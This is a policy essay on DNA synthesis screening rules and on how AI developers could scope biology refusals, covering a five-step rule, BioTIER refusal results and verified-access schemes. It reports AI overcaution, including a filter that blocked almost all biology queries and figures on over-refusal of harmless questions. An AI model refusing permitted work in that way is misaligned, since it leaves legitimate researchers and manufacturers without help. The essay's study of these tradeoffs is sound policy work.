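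The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) did not order any supplier to screen, but it told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that attested to doing so. Two official descriptions of it therefore differ, though both are accurate. Officials announcing it wrote that it "recommends" screening by suppliers, while ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* refers to "requirements" that come with federal life-sciences funding.

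In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the order also called for enforcement mechanisms and a strategy to cover work without federal funding. The deadline passed without a replacement. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, published on October 2, 2026, Ram complained that a stricter standard would apply from October 13 although officials had not issued the promised guidance.

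The White House published the replacement on November 5, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers, which largely vouched for their own compliance under the 2024 framework. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

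A recipient that violates the new policy can lose its current funding and its eligibility for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Funders impose these penalties, as they do for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2024 that such policies lack the force of law but can become mandatory in practice once agencies write them into grant terms. The new policy does not cover private laboratories. NTI quotes a line encouraging its application to all orders, but found no mechanism to bring that about.

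### The bills in Congress and the rules abroad

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would apply to suppliers regardless of who pays for the order. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to issue regulations requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States to screen sequences and customers. Auditors would test compliance at random intervals.

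The list of sequences in S. 3741 is not limited to enhanced agents. Regulators would have to prioritize sequences that could create "pathogens with pandemic potential", a phrase that US research policy in 2024 also used for some unmodified pathogens. Customer checks would apply more widely, except for clearly harmless products. The bill would therefore cover one route to a known agent that the DGOF definition mostly does not cover.

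The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had passed by mid-November. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, which is probably why NTI hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

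In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance asking suppliers to screen. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create legal duties for sellers of synthetic DNA and related products. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares these efforts with those in the United States and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that US conditions for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

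| Text | Who has to follow it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Nobody; voluntary | Available to suppliers |
| US framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, when buying | Replaced |
| US screening policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want certification | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Nobody unless enacted | In committee |
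| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody; voluntary | Available to suppliers |
| EU Biotech Act | Nobody until the European Parliament and Council adopt it | Proposal |

### The June 2026 letter and its critics

In an open letter in June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, reproduces it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, along with biologists, former security officials and executives of DNA suppliers.

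They asked for three things: checks on sequences, checks on customers, and records that would let investigators trace a threat that had evaded both checks. They also argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that someone could trace it. The letter calls the evidence about present threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. That may explain why Sayash Kapoor, a prominent skeptic of claims about AI's powers, signed it.

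The letter contains no requests for AI developers. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the executives as seeking safeguards against a threat their own technology had helped create. It would be awkward for a company that wants the government to require these checks if its model helped people get past them.

Critics of mandates worry about the work and money they require. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports comments on the November policy from several American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected it to add greatly to the workload of institutional biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Screening also costs suppliers money, and a careful company can lose business to one that skips the checks.

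The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) answers that many leading American firms already follow the practices in S. 3741. This is a good reply for those firms, but it hardly addresses small suppliers, which must spread the cost over fewer orders. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, and rules modeled on the largest companies' existing practices could give those companies an advantage. The bill would reduce the burden by allowing faster review for institutions with a proven record and by exempting harmless products, but the exemptions would help a small supplier only if it sells many such products.

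Critics also object to the policy's limited coverage. Esvelt pointed out that the November policy covers only federally funded scientists, a limit that S. 3741 would remove. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthesis is not the only way to make a dangerous pathogen. No American statute could fully resolve her objections. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Funders have a more modest aim. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with access staying cheap and easy for legitimate buyers.

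These criticisms concern how much screening can achieve and who should pay for it, so they give an AI developer no reason to let its model help someone get past a check.

### Defeating a safeguard as a category of its own

A developer could therefore treat help with defeating a biological safeguard as a separate category of request. Its model would not help anyone deceive, disable or evade a check on access to biological agents, genetic material or equipment for producing agents, unless whoever runs the check had authorized it. The rule would apply to any agent, enhanced or not.

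Such a rule is easier to apply than the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention. The developer does not have to work out why the user wants the material, because the request itself shows an intention to mislead a supplier or avoid its checks. The developer also does not need to know which agent is involved, which a user who is hiding something may well not disclose.

The rule has to distinguish defeating a check from passing it honestly. If a supplier has put a start-up's order on hold and the founder asks what documents would show that the company is genuine, the model should help. If the founder instead wants to appear to work for a university, the model should refuse, even if the order is for a harmless gene. Refusing does fairly little harm to an honest customer, because the model can still help with a truthful application.

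Supplier screening is a greater burden for people without a well-known institution, and some of their honest applications may fail. This is a good reason to develop better ways to verify them, but a weak reason to teach people how to deceive suppliers, because attackers could use the same methods.

Anthropic's usage policy already banned getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons, which came close to covering this category. But a user who conceals the purpose of an order will not mention a weapon, so tying the ban to weapons makes it harder to apply to a single request. The ban also covers only regulatory controls, and many suppliers' checks are still voluntary.

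The same rule needs to cover AI agents' own actions, because an agent that places orders could enter the false information itself, while a chatbot might only advise a user on what to write.

### Laws against deception and circumvention

Several US laws already penalize deception or circumvention separately from any resulting harm. They differ in what they protect and in whether the lie must be told to the government.

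| Law | What it forbids | Why it is only a partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Materially false statements in matters within federal jurisdiction | A private supplier's own check may not be a federal matter |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(6) | Lying to a licensed dealer about facts material to the lawfulness of a gun sale | Covers firearms and ammunition only |
| 21 U.S.C. 843(a)(3) | Obtaining a controlled drug by misrepresentation, fraud or deception | Covers listed substances only |
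| 15 CFR 764.2 | Misleading export officials, directly or through another person, and acting to evade export rules | Concerns export controls |
| 17 U.S.C. 1201 | Circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and supplying tools for it | Protects copyright, and does not cover lies told to a salesperson |

The firearms law shows most clearly why deception can matter even when the eventual owner is harmless. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), a man bought a gun for his uncle but stated on the federal form that he was buying it for himself. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction even though his uncle could legally have owned the gun. A seller cannot check a buyer without knowing who the buyer is, so the law requires a truthful answer. For the same reason, a developer could refuse to help someone deceive a DNA supplier, even if the DNA ordered is harmless.

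General fraud law, which prosecutors used in the 1995 plague case, may already cover some lies to DNA suppliers. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person can commit wire fraud by lying to bring about a transaction, even without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. A customer who gives a false identity but pays full price could therefore be committing fraud if the lie was material to the sale.

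S. 3741, a U.S. Senate bill, would add a more specific remedy by letting the Attorney General sue "any person" who violates the screening requirements, "including through providing false or misleading information". Damages could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization. But the bill places those requirements on suppliers, so a court might conclude that a customer who lies to a supplier has not violated them. The Commerce Department could remove this doubt by requiring customers to answer truthfully.

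The copyright statute is in some ways the closest precedent for an AI developer. It protects measures that private companies choose to adopt, whereas the export rules protect a government system. It also covers people who supply the means of circumvention, even if they never circumvent anything themselves. But it defines circumvention in terms of technology, so a developer would have to draw on the firearms or drug laws to cover deception.

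### Compliance staff and screening researchers

Some people have good reasons to ask how a supplier's checks might fail. A compliance officer wants to know whether staff would notice a false identity, and researchers test screening software so that its makers can improve it. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study in *Science* in October 2025 found a gap in suppliers' screening software, and that screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. A model that refused all such questions would slow this work.

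The copyright statute illustrates how a broad ban can deter legitimate research. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in music protection after the recording industry warned that he might face legal action. He presented it later that year. The statute already had an exception for encryption research, but researchers could not be sure they qualified.

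Compliance staff often ask what the rules require, how long to keep records and when to report an order. A model can explain all of that to anyone, so these questions need no exception. The difficult requests are for working methods of getting past a screening check, which few people need.

These few testers are also easier to verify than most scientists. A tester can show permission from the supplier or software company whose system she is testing, while a vaccine researcher can prove where she works but has trouble proving what she intends. The copyright exception for security testing similarly requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, and the one for encryption research considers whether the person has suitable training or employment. Official testing will create more such evidence, because NIST is to test screeners and suppliers under the November policy and S. 3741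 would include adversarial tests in its audits.

An AI company could give these people access through a separate service after confirming their authorization with whoever issued it, and could limit the help to the system they have permission to test. Verification would not stop a dishonest employee of a screening company, who would pass every identity check. It would also exclude independent researchers who have found a problem but lack the supplier's permission to investigate it. A model could still help these researchers write a report to the supplier without developing the method further.

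## Combining the definitions into a rule for AI systems

The table shows which kinds of request each group of definitions would cover if an AI developer adopted it. "Covered" means that the group covers most requests of that kind. "Partly covered" means that it covers some of them, or most of them under a disputed reading of the definitions. "Not covered" means that it covers few or none.

| Request | US research test | Purpose test | Agent and technology controls | Supplier rules | AI thresholds |
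|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing an agent | Covered | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Obtaining a known agent | Not covered | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Producing it in quantity | Not covered | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Formulating it | Partly covered | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
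| Getting past a supplier's check | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |

The research test is the DGOF definition in the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, without its funding condition. The purpose test comes from the Biological Weapons Convention and 18 U.S.C. 175, and its column is filled in for a user with no peaceful justification. The agent and technology controls are the select agent rules and the export regulations. The supplier rules are the November 2026 screening policy and S. 3741, and the AI thresholds are mainly those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

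### The disputed cells

Under the research test, formulation is marked "partly covered" because funding agencies have not settled how far outcome 4 extends. Production in quantity is marked "not covered" because only the widest reading of outcome 4 would include it. For getting past a check, the test covers altering an agent to evade detection but not lying to a supplier.

The purpose test implicitly covers formulation as part of developing or producing a weapon. It covers deceiving a supplier only as a way of acquiring something.

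Suppliers check what a customer orders, so their rules can stop a shipment of genetic material for an enhancement but not the laboratory work that would follow. The AI thresholds are mostly rated "partly covered" because OpenAI and Anthropic imply some stages without naming them.

The purpose test has the fewest gaps, but it is hard to apply to a single question. The research test is easier to apply but leaves out most of the other stages. A developer that wants to cover all five rows therefore has to combine parts of several definitions.

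### A possible rule in five steps

One way to combine the definitions is to ask five questions in order. Most parts of this rule come from existing definitions, but none of the company documents discussed here contains exactly this rule.

1. Stage. Does the request concern enhancing, obtaining, producing, formulating or releasing an agent, or getting past a check on access to one? If not, the model answers normally. It refuses to help anyone get past a check unless whoever runs the check has authorized the work.
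2. Hazard. Could this agent do serious harm if somebody misused it? If not, the model answers, whatever the stage.
3. Specificity. Does the user want a general explanation, or instructions and troubleshooting that someone could act on? The model gives general explanations to anyone.
4. Purpose. Does anything in the conversation suggest a hostile aim, such as a wish to conceal the work? If so, the model refuses. A peaceful aim that the user merely states does not unlock detailed help.
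5. Identity. Has the developer verified the user and approved this kind of work? If so, the model gives detailed help. If not, it gives the general explanation.

A stated hostile aim overrides the order, so the AI system refuses at any step, even if the answer is in a school textbook.

The hazard step needs more than an official list. In their BioTIER test set, Marshall and colleagues tagged the prompts about agents on the US select agent and Australia Group lists. Only 82 of the 249 prompts in the most restricted tier have that tag. Some of the others omit the agent's name so that a model cannot pass by spotting keywords. A developer could start with the lists, add other pathogens that spread easily and cause severe disease, and judge an unnamed agent by what the user reveals about it.

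The hazard rating may also have to change during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions on data about a pathogen during a significant outbreak it causes, because sharing data quickly then has large public-health benefits. The same reasoning would support giving hospitals and health agencies more detailed help with that pathogen, but not giving everyone production instructions.

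The specificity step requires a developer to divide broad subjects into smaller ones. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests starting from biosafety levels and the old DURC policy, then having experts split work with a dangerous pathogen into components such as procurement and cultivation. They would then rate how often each component serves harmless and harmful ends. This would turn a research category into something closer to a rule about stages, but Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may not divide neatly, because every part of it is also essential to harmless work.

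The model should also apply the rule to the whole conversation, not just the latest message, since the answers to several ordinary questions can add up to a detailed plan.

### A manufacturer, a student and an attacker

Suppose a vaccine manufacturer asks why a virus grows less well in its full-scale plant than it did in trials. The request concerns production, and the virus may be hazardous. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, although manufacturers normally use a weakened form. The company wants specific troubleshooting and offers only its own statement as evidence of its purpose, so the decision depends on the identity step. A verified manufacturer gets detailed help, while an unverified one gets a general explanation and an invitation to apply for access.

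The specificity step lets the model answer a student who asks how factories grow bacteria in bulk, because a general explanation is enough. If she then asks for a detailed procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen, the model withholds the details but still explains the principles. This is a real loss if she is honest, but probably a small one, because a student who is legally allowed to handle such a pathogen works in a supervised laboratory that has its own procedures and can apply for access on her behalf.

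The third user says he wants to make people ill and then asks the student's first question. The model refuses, although the answer is in textbooks. If he starts again without mentioning his aim, he gets the same general explanation as the student, but still no detailed help with a hazardous agent. The rule therefore limits the help he can get even when he hides his purpose, which a test based only on purpose would not do.

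His case also shows how much the rule's effect depends on the hazard step. If the developer restricted only select agents, the rule would allow detailed help with producing a bacterium like the one in the 1984 salmonella attack. A threshold low enough to include that bacterium would also affect the many food and hospital laboratories that work with it. None of the definitions discussed so far specifies this threshold.

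### BioTIER as a working example

*BioTIER*, which SecureBio released in July 2026, sorts 542 prompts under a similar scheme. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds before it was included. Marshall and colleagues put 249 in the "Catastrophe Avoidance" tier, for prompts that a model should refuse for nearly everyone; 149 in the "Biomedical DURC" tier, for prompts it should answer only for verified scientists; and 144 in the "Related Biology" tier, for prompts it should answer for anyone.

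The top tier in *BioTIER* includes some enhancement work as well as obtaining live high-risk pathogens and bypassing DNA synthesis screening, so *BioTIER* does not simply reverse the priorities of research policy. It splits requests about obtaining agents between the top two tiers. It puts large-scale production of pathogens or toxins in the top tier and conceptual questions about biomanufacturing in the open one. The tier therefore depends not only on the stage but also on hazard and specificity, which matter in the five-step rule too. *BioTIER* has no separate step for purpose.

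The researchers tested each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. For the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers, the rate of correct refusal ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent. Only ten of these prompts were reliably refused by every model. A strict rule at one company therefore gives limited protection while other capable models answer the same questions, though it still matters if that company's model is much better at biology.

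Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless questions, was less common. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the prompts in the open tier. The model that was best at refusing dangerous requests answered the fewest, 76.3 percent, and its mistakes were mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets such mistakes as misjudgments of the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests, and expects a better definition of that boundary to reduce them.

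One repeat test supports that view. Within weeks, a Google model's rate of correct refusal rose from 45.5 percent to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Over the same period, two other developers' models became less cautious, by 12 and 15 percentage points. Refusal scores should therefore be reported with the test date as well as the model name.

Marshall and colleagues describe their scores as measuring a model's refusal policy and setting an upper limit on the information a user could get. The scores do not measure uplift, because the researchers counted an answer as a failure to refuse if it contained what the user had asked for, whether or not the information was correct or usable. A weak model that answers every dangerous question wrongly may help an attacker less than a strong model that answers a few of them well. The researchers used single questions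 in English and did not test determined attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

The over-refusal results provide little evidence about production work. Only six of the 144 open prompts concern bioprocessing and biomanufacturing, and all six are conceptual. A model could answer them all and still refuse the troubleshooting questions that factory staff ask every week.

### The cost to production work

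Production and formulation are routine work in medicine and food. Vaccine plants, breweries, cheese makers and enzyme manufacturers grow organisms in quantity, and many of them need a product that survives storage and transport. Far fewer people have reason to make a pathogen more dangerous. A rule that restricted every request at the production and formulation stages would therefore block many more legitimate users than a similar rule for enhancement.

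Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a broad filter that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026, the company retrained the filter and reported about 85 percent fewer of these switches in its own tests. It says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the queries that the first filter blocked did not need to be blocked.

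The comparison with a stage rule is imperfect, because the original filter covered nearly a whole science. Even after the update, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still treated virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use. The update helped students and patients most and would have helped vaccine makers much less.

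Wybitul is more optimistic, estimating from Anthropic's published data on Claude use that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of all queries. But the requirement would mainly burden microbiologists, and it could apply to most of what they ask. The estimate also leaves out questions about growing harmless organisms, which a rule based only on the development stage would restrict too.

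The hazard and specificity steps keep the rule from blocking many legitimate users. A brewer is cleared at the hazard step, and a trainee who asks how a vaccine plant works gets an answer at the specificity step. Most of the legitimate users still affected need detailed help with a hazardous agent. A developer can reduce the effect on them by switching to a less capable model, as Anthropic does, or by giving a general answer. Neither will solve a difficult production problem, so these users need some way to get more detailed help.

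### Verified access

Organizations can apply to use OpenAI's main models for biology through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, one of the company's several schemes for verified users. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe a purpose that fits their institution's mission. The approved uses can include vaccine development, quality assurance and "institutionally supervised scientific education", so both the manufacturer and the student's laboratory could qualify. False information on the form is a breach of contract, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

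OpenAI has a separate access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its model series for the life sciences. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI judges applicants on the benefit of their work, their governance and safety oversight, and the security of their access. The scheme opened to companies in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. The vaccine maker Moderna was among the first customers.

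The five-step rule could withhold a few kinds of help even from verified users, as OpenAI does in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The program allows vetted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks content associated with weaponization.

Anthropic's similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic developed its plans for professional access in partnership with the US government.

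The best argument for these schemes is that they need not make anyone worse off. Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for verification only where its model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose no access and can gain more. This argument does not apply to questions the model used to answer freely, because a new check would restrict access users already had. Cost is a smaller problem, at least for simple identity checks, which Wybitul puts at under two dollars per user. Checking an institution's governance surely costs far more.

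### Objections to identity checks

Verification raises privacy concerns because it links a person's name to everything they ask. A company or government could use the records for surveillance, and a leak could expose unpublished research. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' identities. A developer could also let an institution vouch for its staff, so that the developer needs to know the laboratory but not necessarily each scientist. That would make misuse harder to trace to one person unless the institution kept its own records.

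Verification also favors people whose institutions the developer already recognizes. Wybitul warns that certificates available in only some countries could exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere, and suggests manual approval in the meantime. As a small-scale example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a special plan for academic laboratories, but only those at US universities can apply. Independent researchers have no obvious way to get verified.

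Even a perfect identity check would not show what someone intends. Marshall and colleagues list this as one difficulty of giving verified scientists access to their middle tier, along with shared login details, false credentials and differences in how well institutions supervise their staff. The man the Justice Department suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks would presumably have passed any check of his employer and qualifications.

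A user's affiliation with a well-known institution is not always reassuring either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said he found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research, though it was unknown whether the research was meant for weapons. The kind of work and the user's identity were reasons for caution even though Anthropic did not know the purpose.

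These objections are good reasons to limit what verified users can access and to keep monitoring how they use it, but they do not outweigh the value of verification for manufacturing. A vaccine plant has a license, a fixed address and a product that regulators inspect, so a developer can verify it more easily than most users. Verification works less well for start-ups and independent scientists, and a developer that relies on it should expect to pay to review their applications individually.

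### The case for one inherited category

A developer could avoid most of this complexity by adopting one existing category and refusing only what falls within it. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for helping governments and researchers prepare for biological threats, does something like this to limit its approved uses. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research as defined in Executive Order 14292 "or any successor U.S. government framework". When the government issued its detailed definition a month later, OpenAI did not have to rewrite the exclusion.

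Such a rule is predictable. The U.S. Government requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to train their researchers on the category every year, so many scientists will already know roughly where the limit is. They can also cite a public text when they dispute a refusal. Under the five-step rule, they might not know whether a refusal was due to the agent, the level of detail or something they said earlier.

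An inherited category is also easier to audit. An auditor can take a sample of requests, ask experts which ones fall within the seven outcomes, and compare their answers with the model's. The five-step rule requires a judgment at every step. If two reviewers agreed on each step 90 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, they would agree on all five about 59 percent of the time. They would often still reach the same decision, because many requests are settled early, but when they didn't, an auditor would have more trouble explaining why.

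Bloomfield and colleagues want the definitions in their tiers for pathogen data to be "clear and narrowly scoped", so that people apply them consistently and at lower cost. A simple rule that staff and filters apply well could protect the public more than a complicated one that they apply unevenly.

This approach is less simple than it looks, however. Experts disagree about outcome 4, which can be read in two ways, and a rule that inherits the text would inherit that ambiguity. A rule that follows any successor framework also adopts whatever a future government adds or removes, and the U.S. Government plans to review its policy at least every four years. Automatic updating saves work, but it could narrow a developer's safety rule without anyone at the company deciding to narrow it.

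OpenAI's exclusion also suits its setting, because the biodefense plan is for trusted institutions whose identity and purpose OpenAI examines first, and the company's other restrictions still apply. If a developer made the same category its only limit on requests from anonymous, unvetted users, its model could give them detailed help with obtaining and producing a dangerous natural pathogen without breaking the developer's rule.

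A developer can avoid that result and keep much of the clarity by using the inherited category for enhancement and publishing a separate, equally short rule for each of the other four kinds of request. Auditors could then test each rule on its own. For the hazard and specificity steps, they would need agreed examples, such as a reviewed set of production questions from vaccine and food companies. *BioTIER*'s six conceptual prompts do not provide such examples.
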